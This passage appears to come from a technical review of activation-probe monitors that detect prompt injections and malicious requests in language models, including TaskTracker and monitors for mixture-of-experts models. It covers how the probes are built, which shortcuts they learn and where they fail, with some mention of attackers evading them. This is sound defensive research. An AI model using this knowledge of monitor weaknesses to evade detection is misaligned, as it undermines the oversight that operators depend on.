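
| | Training | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | paragraphs from SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages | longer passages from HotpotQA, a similar set, for clean examples; mainly unused SQuAD paragraphs for poisoned ones |
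| Primary task | one question or one general request, such as a summary | one question, or a question plus a general request |
| Triggers | announcements that an instruction follows | sentences modelled on known attacks |
| Payloads | trivia, language tasks, everyday instructions | coding tasks, harmful requests, jailbreaks |
| Clean examples | 418,110 | 31,134 |
| Poisoned examples | 418,110 | 31,134 |

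Jailbreaks are prompts written to defeat a model's safety training. The researchers left them and all other malicious requests out of the probe's training set, so a good test score would mean that the probe also works on attacks unlike its training examples. The linear probe reached an AUC of 0.9986 even when trained on only 5% of the training set, about 40,000 examples.

The test set is varied, but its examples are built the same way as the training examples, by inserting an instruction into an encyclopedia passage. Such passages seldom tell the reader to do anything, so a probe that reacts to any instruction in a document would do well on this test but badly on an inbox full of ordinary requests.

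### From two readings to one score

The researchers ran each example through the model twice, once with the primary task alone and once with the document added. Both times, they wrapped the input in a prompt asking the model to list its tasks and recorded the activations at the last token. They then subtracted the first set of activations from the second at each layer to get the activation delta.

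The subtraction helps because users can ask for anything. Activations after a translation request differ from those after a history question, and a fixed cut-off would have to suit both. With a delta, each conversation supplies its own point of comparison. For a linear probe, the effect is easy to write down:

w·(with − without) + b = w·with + (b − w·without)

The right-hand side shows that a probe on deltas applies the weights w to the activations with the document, but uses an offset that changes with the user's request.

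In this invented example, the activations have three entries instead of thousands. After the user's request alone, they are (0.5, −0.3, 0.8). A poisoned document changes them to (0.6, 0.9, 0.9), and a clean one to (0.7, −0.2, 0.8). The probe has w = (0.2, 2.0, −0.5) and b = −1.

| Document | Delta | w·delta + b | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned | (0.1, 1.2, 0.1) | 0.02 + 2.40 − 0.05 − 1 = 1.37 | 0.80 |
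| Clean | (0.2, 0.1, 0) | 0.04 + 0.20 − 0 − 1 = −0.76 | 0.32 |

With a threshold of 0.5, the monitor flags only the poisoned document. Abdelnabi and colleagues used logistic regression to find w and b, and trained a separate probe for each layer they tested.

They also tried a more elaborate probe, a small neural network E that converts the activations of several layers into a list of 1,024 numbers. It learns from triplets. Each triplet contains the activations for a task alone (t), for the task with a clean document (c) and for a task with a poisoned document (p). The penalty is

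max(0, ‖E(t) − E(c)‖² − ‖E(t) − E(p)‖² + 0.3)

where ‖ ‖² is the squared distance between two lists. Suppose the clean example is at a squared distance of 0.2 from the task alone. A poisoned example at 0.4 incurs a penalty of 0.1, so training pushes it further away. From 0.5 onwards the penalty is zero. With arbitrary triplets, the penalty soon fell close to zero while the network still did poorly on new data. The researchers therefore searched each batch for poisoned examples that were still too close. In use, the monitor computes the distance between the two readings and raises an alarm if it is too large.

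The triplet network's extra complexity did not improve detection. For all five models with results for both methods, the best linear probe was more accurate than the best triplet network, which had an AUC between 0.983 and 0.994. But the distances can help locate an attack. When the researchers fed documents to Mixtral word by word, the average distance over 2,300 poisoned examples began to rise at the injected instruction and kept rising as the model processed more of it.

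### Choosing a layer

The table gives the AUC of the linear probes on the test set. Layer numbers start at 0.

| Layer | Mistral 7B | Llama-3 8B | Mixtral 8x7B | Phi-3 mini | Phi-3 medium | Llama-3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.701 | 0.738 | 0.829 | 0.724 | 0.616 | 0.668 |
| 7 | 0.984 | 0.955 | 0.995 | 0.997 | 0.995 | 0.968 |
| 15 | 0.993 | 0.989 | 0.999 | 0.993 | 0.989 | 0.994 |
| 23 | 0.999 | 0.994 | 0.999 | 0.998 | 0.993 | 0.990 |
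| 31 | 0.999 | 0.972 | 0.995 | 0.996 | 0.996 | 0.994 |

Layer 31 is the last layer of Mistral 7B, Llama-3 8B, Mixtral and Phi-3 mini, but only about 40% of the way through Llama-3 70B. After layer 31, the 70B model's AUC declines, reaching 0.933 at layers 71 and 79.

The first layer gives a weak signal in every model, and the last layer is a poor default. The differences in AUC look small because AUC is close to its maximum. In Llama-3 8B, the probe puts about 6 in 1,000 pairs of poisoned and clean examples in the wrong order at layer 23, compared with 28 at the last layer. In Llama-3 70B, the number of misordered pairs per 1,000 rises from 6 at the best layers to 67 at the last. One possible reason for the weaker results at the last layer is that final layers specialise in choosing the next token.

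A researcher should choose the layer using validation data, which are labelled examples kept out of both training and the final test. The usual procedure is to train a probe at each candidate layer, compare the probes on the validation data, and run the final test once, on the best one. Choosing the layer with the highest score in the table above would mean selecting it on the test set. This would hardly matter with five candidate layers and 62,268 examples, but with 80 layers and a few hundred examples, much of the best layer's lead could be luck.

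Several layers often score about equally well on the validation data. Kale and Vishwanath trained injection probes on six open models and found scores near 1.0 at most layers. From the layers scoring within 0.005 of the best, they chose the one closest to the middle of the model, though they acknowledge that this was not the best layer for every model. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, repeated the layer selection on eight splits of a 450-prompt dataset. For Llama-3.1-8B, the selected layer ranged from 12 to 23. A published "best layer" from a small dataset is therefore only a rough guide.

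### Comparison with text classifiers

Abdelnabi and colleagues compared a TaskTracker probe on Phi-3 medium with two detectors that read text: Prompt Guard, an open classifier from Meta, and Prompt Shields, a proprietary one from Microsoft. They used their own test set and a private Microsoft set of about 13,000 cases. The private set includes documents of more than 10,000 tokens, text in several languages, encoded instructions, computer code and synthetic emails.

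| Detector | AUC, main test set | AUC, private test set |
|---|---|---|
| TaskTracker probe | 0.996 | 0.934 |
| TaskTracker probe after retraining | not applicable | 0.989 |
| Prompt Shields | 0.988 | 0.959 |
| Prompt Guard | 0.974 | 0.728 |

On the private set, the probe's share of wrongly ordered pairs rose from 0.4% to 6.6%, and it did worse than Prompt Shields. Microsoft had trained Prompt Shields on data similar to the private set, while the researchers had trained the probe only on encyclopedia passages with harmless injections. When they retrained the probe on the same data as Prompt Shields, the probe did better.

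The training data probably accounts for much of the ranking on both sets. The main test set follows the same recipe as the probe's training examples, which gives the probe an advantage over classifiers that never trained on them. The private set gave Prompt Shields the same kind of advantage. The probe's score of 0.934, down from 0.996, is the better guide to what an operator could expect on the first day in a new application. The recovery after retraining is useful to operators who have labelled examples from the application, because retraining a linear probe takes little computation.

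### Three innocent explanations

A high AUC shows that clean and poisoned examples differ in their activations, but the probe could be reacting to document length, a sudden change of topic or the mere presence of a question. Abdelnabi and colleagues tested all three possibilities.

Inserting an instruction makes a document longer, so the probe could have learned to detect length instead. In the test set, however, the clean HotpotQA passages usually have several paragraphs, while most injections are in shorter SQuAD passages. A probe that relied on length would have scored many clean passages as more likely to be poisoned than the passages with injections. But because the clean and poisoned test examples come from different collections, they may also differ in other ways. The probe cannot have learned those differences in training, where both classes used SQuAD, but they could still shift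 its scores.

To test whether the monitor relied on topic, the researchers injected a different question about the paragraph the user had asked about. On Phi-3 mini, the AUC was 0.98 at layer 0 and 0.999 at layers 7, 15 and 23. In another test, the user and the attacker asked for translations into different languages. The paper reports the same five AUCs for both tests, which is unlikely to be a coincidence, so at least one set may be a copying error.

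Wen, Wang and colleagues (2025) report contrary evidence in *Defending against Indirect Prompt Injection by Instruction Detection*, which proposes a competing method. They tested TaskTracker on injected instructions that closely resembled the user's. Its accuracy was about 71% in both of their scenarios, while their own detector exceeded 99%. The two results may be compatible, because accuracy depends on the threshold and AUC does not. A probe can rank examples well and still misclassify many of them if all the scores have shifted. But the claim that TaskTracker works when the injected and user tasks are similar still needs an independent test.

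The control with questions is the most informative of the three. The poisoned documents contained a direct request, such as "please answer: what's the capital of France?", while the clean ones contained the same question as part of the prose, such as "you may be wondering what the capital of France is". The next table compares Phi-3 mini's results on this control with its results on the main test.

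| Test | Layer 0 | Layer 7 | Layer 15 | Layer 23 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main test set | 0.724 | 0.997 | 0.993 | 0.998 | 0.996 |
| Same question in both documents | 0.618 | 0.577 | 0.989 | 0.997 | 0.994 |

Probes at layers 7 and 23 look equally good on the main test. When both documents contain the same question, the layer 23 probe still separates the two cases, but the layer 7 probe is barely better than chance, so it had apparently been detecting little more than the presence of a question. Validation data for choosing a layer should include difficult harmless examples, since easy ones may not reveal which layers depend on a superficial cue. Even probes at later layers might be detecting something other than the difference between data and instructions, because some of the clean documents also answer their own question ("The answer is Paris").

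### What the probe responds to

Other experiments help show whether the probe detects the text or the model's reaction to it. Abdelnabi and colleagues asked Mixtral to summarise 1,000 recorded conversations between people and ChatGPT, which are full of instructions not meant for Mixtral. On the triplet network's scale, ordinary clean documents average 0.55 and poisoned ones 1.57. The conversations averaged 1.15 with a plain request for a summary and 0.54 when the request insisted that Mixtral ignore any instructions inside. The conversations were of the same kind in both cases, so the difference must come from how the request affected the model's processing. They take this as a sign that their method detects the instructions a model is likely to act on.

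For an operator, the 1.15 is also a warning. Nobody had attacked these conversations, yet they scored more than halfway from clean to poisoned.

Another result fits the researchers' interpretation less well. They let the models answer the poisoned examples and had GPT-4 judge whether each model had carried out the injected task, refused it or not reacted to it. The distances were similar in all three cases. The monitor therefore seems to detect that the model has encountered a foreign instruction, not whether the instruction changed its behavior. That is useful for early warning, but the finding is weaker than the term "task drift" suggests.

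Abdelnabi and colleagues say it is "still unclear what these activations really capture". The activations might represent the content of the tasks or only reflect structure, such as an instruction appearing in an unusual place. The researchers think the good results from early layers may point to structure. Their control with naturally phrased questions supports this for the early layers, but the later layers remain unexplained.

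### The case that probes learn surface patterns

In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) argue that this problem affects probes for malicious requests in general. They studied seven chat models from the Gemma-3, Llama-3.1 and Qwen2.5 families, with 4 to 72 billion parameters. For each prompt, they took the last layer's activations at the last token, without subtracting anything. They then trained a support vector machine, another standard classifier, on these activations to separate malicious prompts from harmless ones.

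Accuracy was at least 98% when training and test prompts came from the same collections. The researchers then trained the probe on harmless instructions from the Alpaca set and malicious prompts from either BeaverTailsEval or ForbiddenQuestions, and tested it on other collections. The table shows some of the results.

| Model | Malicious training prompts | Accuracy on the same collections | Harmless Dolly prompts flagged | Malicious HarmBench prompts caught | Malicious AdvBench prompts caught |
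|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | BeaverTailsEval | 99.5% | 14.0% | 29.0% | 41.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | ForbiddenQuestions | 99.4% | 5.8% | 7.5% | 15.2% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | BeaverTailsEval | 99.6% | 14.4% | 13.0% | 16.7% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | ForbiddenQuestions | 99.4% | 5.4% | 0.5% | 0.4% |

In the last row, the probe flagged harmless prompts about ten times as often as malicious ones. A badly placed threshold could explain a low catch rate alone, since the scores might still rank malicious prompts above harmless ones, but it does not explain this result. Part of the reason may be that the probe learned to tell questions from commands, since ForbiddenQuestions consists largely of questions, while most prompts in Alpaca and AdvBench are commands. Using an earlier layer did not solve the problem. On Llama-3.1-8B, the probe trained on BeaverTailsEval caught 23.3% of AdvBench prompts from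 the first layer and 31.7% from the middle one.

Further experiments tested which cues the probes used. A naive Bayes classifier, which only counts words and short phrases, was 84% to 100% accurate when training and test prompts came from the same collections. The activations therefore added little on these datasets.

Wang and colleagues then used GPT-4o to replace the harmful content of malicious prompts while keeping the sentence structure, for example by changing "How to make a bomb" to "How to make a bread". A probe on Llama-3.1-8B flagged about 79% of the harmless rewrites of AdvBench prompts. When GPT-4o rephrased these rewrites to remove the original structure, the probe flagged only 4%. Alarming words also had an effect. The probes flagged 40% to 80% of the safe half of XSTest, which includes questions such as how to kill a Python process.

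The models did far better than the probes when Wang and colleagues asked them whether a prompt was harmful. Three of the models classified between 96.5% and 99.8% of the malicious prompts correctly. The models contained the necessary knowledge, but the probes had relied on something else.

### Training data as the cause

Wang and colleagues conclude that learning superficial patterns is inherent to probing, which is a broader claim than their experiments support. The malicious prompts in their training sets came from one collection and the harmless prompts from another, so a probe could separate them by stylistic differences such as grammar, without learning about harm. Training a probe on harmless prompts with the same form as the malicious ones would show whether the method or the data is at fault, but they did not run this experiment.

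Kale and Vishwanath ran a comparable experiment for prompt injection using AgentDojo, a benchmark in which AI agents handle simulated banking, office, Slack and travel tasks. In the usual evaluation, the harmless examples are other moments from conversations that contain an attack. In this setup, a classifier without access to the activations or the content of the text had an AUC of 0.91 to 0.98, close to the probes' 0.97 to 1.00. It used only seven numbers, such as the step in the conversation and the length of the latest text.

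They then built better harmless examples of two kinds. A "clean twin" is the same moment in the same task without the injection, and a "look-alike" has the formatting of an attack but contains a harmless notice. The next table shows the results of adding these examples to the training data without changing the type of classifier. All figures are medians over six models.

| | Familiar applications, usual data | Familiar applications, added examples | New applications, usual data | New applications, added examples |
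|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC, attack against clean twin | 0.92 | 0.98 | 0.91 | 0.92 |
| Clean twins flagged | 59% | 17% | 39% | 6% |
| Look-alikes flagged | 95% | 11% | 81% | 10% |
| Harmless instructions to a human flagged | 81% | 33% | 58% | 15% |
| Attacks without special formatting flagged | 97% | 96% | 89% | 58% |
| Successful attacks caught at a strict threshold | 91% | 95% | 69% | 82% |

The false alarms fell sharply, so the probe's reliance on surface patterns came largely from its training data. But none of the probes had been trained on harmless instructions to a human reader, such as a request to bring a laptop to a workshop, and even the improved probe flagged a third of these in familiar applications. In new applications, it also missed many more of the attacks that had no special formatting. The look-alikes all used one attack template, and when Kale and Vishwanath put harmless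 notices into two other templates, the improved probe flagged 49% of them in familiar applications.

The strict threshold in the last row flags about 1% of normal text in the training applications. Most clean twins no longer trigger any of the probes at this threshold, so the shortcut does less damage than at the default threshold, but it is also harder to notice.

The added examples also helped a word-counting classifier. On AgentDojo, this classifier separated attacks from their clean counterparts at least as well as the probe did. The probe's advantage was that its threshold carried over to new applications, where it caught 82% of successful attacks, compared with 38% for the word-counting classifier.

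#### Malicious requests again

David and Fomin (2026), who work at the security company Zenity, come closest to replying to Wang and colleagues. In *Prompted to Discriminate*, they used 13 benchmarks, training probes on many datasets at once and testing them on a dataset left out of training. On Llama-3.1-8B, the AUC for the left-out HarmBench prompts was 0.81. It rose to 0.91 when they added a short instruction after the user's message that asked the model to classify the message as malicious or benign. The average gain over nine datasets was 3.8 points of AUC on Llama, 3.2 on Gemma and 0.6 on Qwen.

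The meaningless labels "A" and "B" helped almost as much on Llama and Gemma. David and Fomin say this answers the criticism about trigger words, because the added instruction contained no attack vocabulary. It answers only part of that criticism, because the users' messages still contained such words and the probes could have relied on them. David and Fomin concede the other criticism, about sentence patterns, and do not claim that their probes recognise harm itself. Their result does show that varied training data and a better reading position can prevent the kind of collapse that Wang and colleagues found.

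Tsatsos trained probes on the full XSTest set, in which safe and unsafe prompts contain the same alarming words ("How can I kill a Python process?" and "How can I kill a person?"). On types of prompt left out of training, the probes on four base models had AUCs between 0.878 and 0.931, while the best text-only classifier reached 0.728, so the probes had learned more than vocabulary. On prompts from another source, OR-Bench, their AUCs fell to between 0.669 and 0.840, compared with 0.640 for the text classifier. They flagged at most 3% of everyday instructions but 29% to 42% of harmless requests that sounded dangerous. At a threshold that caught 90% of unsafe XSTest prompts, they caught only 19% to 34% of the toxic prompts in OR-Bench.

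An evaluation that only compares the two prompts in each matched pair can make a probe look better than it is. Suppose a probe scores the harmful and harmless requests in one pair 0.9 and 0.7, and those in another pair 0.5 and 0.3. The harmful request scores higher in both pairs, but no single threshold separates the harmful requests from the harmless ones. A threshold of 0.6, for example, flags one harmless request and misses one harmful one. *The Entanglement Wall* (2026) reports this kind of overlap in pairs of harmful and harmless requests on the same topic, even for probes that separate broad collections well.

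Work on deception suggests that ordinary training can teach a probe accidental signals along with a general one. Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, trained a probe on Llama-3.1-8B with role-playing scenarios. Its AUC was 0.706 on an unfamiliar test about concealed insider trading. They then restricted the probe to 19 directions in the activations that seemed likely to apply beyond role-playing, based on a language model's descriptions of them. The AUC rose to 0.881 without any examples from the new test. On another test, about models that deliberately underperform, the same method raised the AUC only from 0.606 to 0.662.

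#### What this means for TaskTracker

TaskTracker avoids some of these problems. Its clean and poisoned training examples use the same documents and the same kinds of user task, so a probe cannot tell them apart by the style of the collection they came from. Kale and Vishwanath also point out that its comparison holds the conversation fixed, which removes position as a cue. Wang and colleagues' results are therefore stronger evidence against probes for malicious requests than against TaskTracker.

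The remaining cue that TaskTracker could rely on is instruction-like text, because every poisoned training document contains an injected instruction and most clean ones probably contain none. The control with natural questions rules out only the simplest version of this shortcut. A stronger test would use manuals, recipes and work emails, which contain many legitimate instructions to a human reader. Until someone runs that test, it is safest to describe TaskTracker as a good detector of instructions in text that should not contain any.

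### Controls for a new monitor

The controls in the checklist catch different faults, so passing one does not make the others unnecessary. The shuffled-label control is the easiest to misinterpret. A linear probe on 4,096 entries can perfectly separate almost any 4,097 texts, whatever their labels, so perfect accuracy on a small training set is uninformative. Yoo and Skapars cite Hewitt and Liang's related 2019 argument that high accuracy alone does not show that a model represents a property, because the probe may have learned the task on its own.

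To run the control, a researcher shuffles the labels at random and repeats the entire procedure, including the choice of layer. The average AUC on new texts should be 0.5. A higher value means that information is leaking from the test into training, for example because the researcher chose whichever of 32 layers scored highest on the test set. If duplicate texts get the same shuffled label, the control can also reveal copies that appear in both training and test data. It cannot detect a shortcut such as length, because shuffling breaks the link between length and the label too.

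None of these controls covers attackers who adapt to the monitor. Kale and Vishwanath cite earlier research in which such attackers evaded activation-based detectors.

| Control | How to run it | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Text-only baseline | Train a word-counting classifier on the same examples, and another on simple facts such as length and position | Either one comes close to the probe's AUC |
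| Matched pairs | For each dangerous text, add a harmless one with the same topic, length, wording and format, then apply one threshold to all of them | The probe flags many of the harmless texts |
| Held-out sources | Leave entire collections out of training, including harmless ones, and keep the threshold fixed | AUC falls, or the false positive rate changes sharply |
| Shuffled labels | Randomise the labels and repeat everything, including the choice of layer, several times | The average AUC on new texts is above 0.5 |

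## Building monitors for mixture-of-experts models

TaskTracker's linear probes reached an AUC of 0.999 on Mixtral, as high as on any dense model in the study, even though Abdelnabi and colleagues did not adapt the method to it. In each Mixtral layer, a router and eight experts replace the single feed-forward block of a dense model, but the residual stream works the same way. A monitor can therefore read the residual stream without accessing the experts. It can also read the router's scores or the outputs of individual experts. These signals differ in the resources they require and in how they fail.

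### One Mixtral layer

After the attention block, the router multiplies the token's vector x by a matrix W_g to get eight scores, one per expert. The layer keeps the two highest scores, and softmax turns them into weights that sum to 1. The two chosen experts then process x, and the layer adds up their weighted outputs. Siddiky (2026), in *Safety-Oriented Routing Analysis of Mixtral MoE Under Benign and Harmful Prompts*, gives a formula equivalent to

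y = Σ softmax(Top2(x·W_g))_i × E_i(x)

Here i runs over the eight experts, and E_i(x) is the output of expert i, a vector with 4,096 entries. The six other experts have a weight of zero, so the model does not need to compute their outputs. The layer adds y to the residual stream. (The vector x is a rescaled copy of the stream.)

Suppose the router gives one token these invented scores:

| Expert | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
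|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 0.4 | 2.1 | −0.3 | 0.9 | 1.4 | −1.0 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Weight | 0 | 0.67 | 0 | 0 | 0.33 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Experts 1 and 4 have the highest scores, 2.1 and 1.4. The weight of expert 1 is e^2.1 / (e^2.1 + e^1.4) = 8.17 / 12.22 = 0.67, which leaves 0.33 for expert 4. Suppose each vector has three entries instead of 4,096, and expert 1 outputs (0.6, −0.2, 1.0) while expert 4 outputs (−0.3, 0.8, 0.4). The weighted sum is y = (0.30, 0.13, 0.80). Adding y to a residual stream of (1.0, −0.5, 0.2) gives (1.30, −0.37, 1.00).

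The scores of the other six experts do not affect the result. Expert 3's score could rise from 0.9 to 1.3 without changing the output. At 1.5, however, expert 3 would replace expert 4, and the layer would suddenly add the output of a different network.

Newer models usually have more and smaller experts. Mixtral uses one of 28 possible pairs of experts in each layer. Qwen3-30B-A3B uses 8 of 128 experts, which allows about 1.4 trillion sets per layer. A researcher could count how often each of Mixtral's 28 pairs occurs with dangerous prompts, but most of Qwen's sets would never occur in any dataset. A monitor for such a model has to use the router scores as numerical inputs or treat each expert separately.

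Some designs also have shared experts, which process every token without the router choosing them. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Ying, Lin and colleagues, 2025) measured which experts contributed most to the answers of 13 open models on mathematics, coding and general-knowledge tests. In every model examined that had shared experts, the ten experts that contributed most often on the general-knowledge test MMLU were all shared. A router-based monitor may have no score for these experts, since their weight can be fixed at 1.

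### Three places to read

The table compares the options for Mixtral. Storage assumes 2 bytes per number and all 32 layers.

| | Residual stream | Router scores | Outputs of single experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data for one token | 4,096 numbers per layer | 8 numbers per layer, 256 in total | 4,096 numbers for each of two experts per layer |
| Storage per token | 262 KB | 0.5 KB | 524 KB |
| Availability | every token | every token | only when the router picks the expert, on average for one token in four |
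| Recording | same hook as for a dense model | hook on each router | hook on each expert, or modified model code |
| Main weakness | does not show which expert contributed what | only eight directions per layer | missing readings |

#### The residual stream

A residual-stream probe needs no redesign because the layer sums the experts' outputs before adding them to the stream. Whichever two experts the router picks, the layer adds one vector of 4,096 entries, and the probe computes w·x + b as usual. An expert can affect the model's answer only through what it adds to the stream, so there is no separate channel between experts for the probe to miss.

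When two experts have almost the same score, a small rounding difference can decide which one the layer uses. The same prompt may then produce noticeably different activations in another batch or at another precision. In a dense model, the same rounding difference would usually have a smaller effect. Recording which experts each layer used takes 64 small integers per token in Mixtral and makes these differences easy to trace.

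Unfamiliar text could also cause a probe to fail if the router sends the text to experts that were rarely active on the probe's training data, because those experts may add vectors unlike those it was trained on. TaskTracker's result on Mixtral shows no sign of this problem, even though its test attacks were of different kinds from the injected instructions in the training data.

#### The router's scores

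The router's scores take up about one five-hundredth of the space of the stream, and the model has to compute them anyway. They also contain less information. Suppose a probe multiplies one layer's eight scores by a list of weights v. Then

v·(x·W_g) = x·(W_g v)

A linear probe with weights v on the router scores is equivalent to a linear probe on the router's input x with weights W_g v. It can therefore use only eight of the 4,096 directions in x, and training selected those directions for routing, not for detecting danger. A linear probe that reads x itself can use the same eight directions and all the others. The probe on the scores has fewer weights, so it may need fewer labelled examples, but this advantage shrinks in models with many experts. Qwen3-30B-A3B, for example, has 48 layers with 128 experts each, so its routers produce 6,144 scores per token.

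Yang, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Reading, Not Manipulating*, built a monitor from router scores alone. They used two mixture-of-experts models that accept images as well as text, Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B and Kimi-VL-A3B. They trained a logistic-regression probe on the router scores from all mixture-of-experts layers at the last prompt token of each request. If the probe's score exceeded a threshold, the system refused the request before the model generated anything.

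The main dataset, HoliSafe, sorts requests by whether the image, the text and their combination are safe. The training data had 1,000 examples from each of five categories, plus 200 ordinary questions about images. The first row of the table shows the percentage of safe requests the system refused, and the other rows show the percentage of harmful requests that still succeeded.

| Request | Qwen3-VL alone | Qwen3-VL with monitor | Kimi-VL alone | Kimi-VL with monitor |
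|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 3.0 | 5.5 | 3.0 | 12.0 |
| Harmful only in combination | 50.5 | 2.0 | 97.0 | 1.0 |
| Harmful text, safe image | 15.0 | 0.0 | 74.0 | 0.5 |
| Harmful image, safe text | 84.5 | 14.5 | 93.0 | 13.5 |
| Both harmful | 15.0 | 0.0 | 72.0 | 0.0 |

The monitor performs well even when neither the image nor the text is harmful by itself. On two other collections of harmful requests, no attack succeeded against either model. However, a monitor that flagged everything would also block every attack, so false alarms on unfamiliar harmless requests matter too. MMMU, a test of general ability with images, gives some indication of how common they are. With the monitor, accuracy on a subset of the test fell from 43.0% to 41.5% for Qwen3-VL and from 43.0% to 37.0% for Kimi-VL. If the monitor was equally likely to block questions the model would have got right and wrong, it blocked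 about 3% of the questions for Qwen3-VL and 14% for Kimi-VL. Blocking 14% of harmless requests would be too much for most services.

Yang and colleagues also trained monitors on early, middle and late layers separately. Monitors trained on each group caught nearly all requests that were harmful only in combination, with 2.0% to 2.5% succeeding. The false refusal rate varied more, from 14.5% with early layers to 9.5% with middle layers and 5.5% with late layers. Using all layers also gave 5.5%, so an operator could perhaps record only the late layers.

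In the same experiments, changing the router's scores to favour experts associated with refusal had little effect. On Qwen3-VL, it lowered the overall error from 33.6% to 32.1% at best, compared with 4.4% for the monitor. The experts selected for this intervention accounted for only a small part of the monitor's weight. The monitor apparently used many small differences across the routers, which would explain why changing the scores of a few experts made little difference.

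Router scores are also a weak measure of how much an expert contributes. Herbst and colleagues point out that an expert can have a high score and still output a vector close to zero. This need not harm a probe that only detects a statistical pattern, but it makes the probe's weights a poor guide to which experts matter.

#### The output of a single expert

A probe on one expert has no input when the router does not pick that expert. If the probe reads a fixed position, such as the last prompt token, this happens on average for three in four prompts in Mixtral and 15 in 16 in Qwen3-30B-A3B. Replacing the missing output with zeros lets the probe run, but the probe then learns partly from whether the expert was picked, which the router's scores already show.

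*SAFEx* (2025), a framework for finding experts that affect a model's safety, describes another option, a linear probe on one expert's average output across all input tokens. This works better for long prompts, because a short prompt may not activate a given expert at all. If tokens chose experts independently and evenly, a given expert would be absent from a 20-token prompt only 0.3% of the time in Mixtral, but more than a quarter of the time in Qwen. The real rates are probably higher, because experts are not used evenly and neighbouring tokens often go to the same expert. Averaging can also dilute a short injected instruction in a long document.

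Shared experts avoid the problem because they process every token, but Mixtral has none. Recording individual experts' outputs also takes more engineering, because fast serving programs typically process the chosen experts in a combined GPU operation and return only the weighted sum. A researcher therefore has to use slower code or modify the program. These drawbacks seem to make single experts better suited to studying how a model works than to monitoring it.

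### Do harmful prompts take a different route?

If harmful prompts activated particular experts, a monitor could watch for those experts. In a course project at the University of Hawai'i at Mānoa, Siddiky looked for such a pattern in the chat version of Mixtral, using ten benign and ten harmful prompts. For each prompt, Siddiky used hooks on the routers to count how often each expert was among the top two in its layer, across all 256 layer-expert pairs, and then converted the counts into shares within each layer.

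The table shows some of the results. The effective number of experts measures how evenly a layer spreads its tokens across experts. It would be 8 if every expert received the same number of tokens and 1 if a single expert received them all.

| Measure | Benign | Harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Layer-expert pairs needed to cover 80% of routing, average per prompt | 151.1 | 154.3 |
| Share of the busiest expert, average over layers | 0.244 | 0.237 |
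| Effective number of experts, average over layers | 6.74 | 6.87 |
| Effective number of experts, last eight layers | 6.80 | 7.09 |

Benign and harmful prompts used the experts in much the same way. Routing was most concentrated around layers 8 to 15 for both, and was slightly more even for harmful prompts in the last eight layers. When Siddiky compared individual pairs, 216 of the 256 had similar shares in both groups, 22 had clearly larger shares for benign prompts, and 18 had clearly larger shares for harmful ones.

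These 40 pairs are weak evidence of specialisation. Siddiky counted a difference in share of at least 0.05 as clear, and acknowledges choosing this cut-off by looking at the results. With only ten prompts per group, topic and wording could produce differences of this size even if harmfulness had no effect. Shuffling the labels would show how many pairs pass the cut-off by chance.

Siddiky also measured how sensitive the model's prediction error was to small changes in each router's weights. By this measure, even fewer pairs differed between benign and harmful prompts, with 245 of the 256 similar in both groups. The most influential pairs were concentrated in the last layers, and eight of the top ten were the same for both groups, compared with only three of the top ten by selection count. The layers that concentrate their tokens on fewer experts are therefore not the layers where routing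 matters most to the prediction.

#### Work on safety-critical experts

Other researchers report that small groups of experts have a large influence on safety. These researchers made different comparisons from those in the Mixtral study, so their finding doesn't necessarily contradict it.

*SAFEx* starts with three groups of prompts: ordinary harmful requests, jailbroken versions of them, and benign requests. It repeatedly samples from each group and keeps the experts that are among the most active in every sample. It labels experts that are highly active on both ordinary and jailbroken harmful requests as identifying harmful content, and those that are highly active only on the ordinary harmful requests as controlling refusal. Disabling a small number of the refusal experts made the tested models refuse fewer harmful requests.

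The first label needs further evidence because its definition does not involve the benign group, so an expert that is active on all English text would qualify. *SAFEx* addresses this by training linear probes on the selected experts and comparing them with probes on five randomly chosen nearby experts. Its routing results agree with the Mixtral study, since benign and ordinary harmful requests activated similar experts. Jailbreaks, which also change the form of a prompt, shifted routing more clearly.

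Liang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Routing-Aware Safety Alignment for Mixture-of-Experts Models*, leave benign prompts out of this step completely. They pair a harmful request that the model refuses with a jailbroken version of the same request that it answers, then compute for each expert

Δ = (share of jailbroken prompts that activate it) − (share of refused prompts that activate it)

Experts with a large Δ count as safety-critical. Liang and colleagues made OLMoE, Qwen3-30B-A3B and Mixtral much more resistant to jailbreaks by retraining only these experts, at first with the router fixed. Their measure finds experts associated with a successful disguise. Both prompts in each pair are harmful, so the measure cannot show whether an expert distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones.

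The findings are compatible because the Mixtral study measured how often experts are used, while the work on safety-critical experts examined which ones affect refusal. An expert can be used about equally often on benign and harmful prompts and still be necessary for refusing. Siddiky found some evidence of this in Mixtral too, since suppressing five of the experts used more often on benign prompts reduced refusals from 24 to 14 out of 100 harmful prompts. The size of the effect is uncertain, though, because the unmodified model refused 34 out of 100 in a second experiment, so the baseline varied by as much as the supposed effect.

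#### Small differences can still add up

Yang and colleagues could build an accurate monitor from router scores even if harmful and benign prompts use similar experts. Their models and data were different, but small differences across many scores can also add up to a large one. Suppose 100 scores each differ between harmful and benign prompts by 0.2 standard deviations. One score alone would give an AUC of about 0.56, barely better than chance. If the scores varied independently, adding them up would increase the separation to 0.2 × √100 = 2 standard deviations and the AUC to about 0.92. Real router scores are correlated, so the gain would be smaller.

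The two studies also recorded different data. Siddiky counted how often each expert was chosen across all tokens, which loses the size of the scores and the position of each token. Yang and colleagues kept the full scores at the last prompt token, where the model has processed the entire request. A monitor based on routing should also use the full scores at that token, since counting the busiest experts is unlikely to be enough.

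Later safety training can also affect a router-based monitor. In a second training step, Liang and colleagues adjust the routers so that jailbroken prompts follow routes similar to those of refused prompts. This helps the model resist jailbreaks but would weaken any monitor that detects jailbreaks by their unusual routing.

### Are experts easier to probe?

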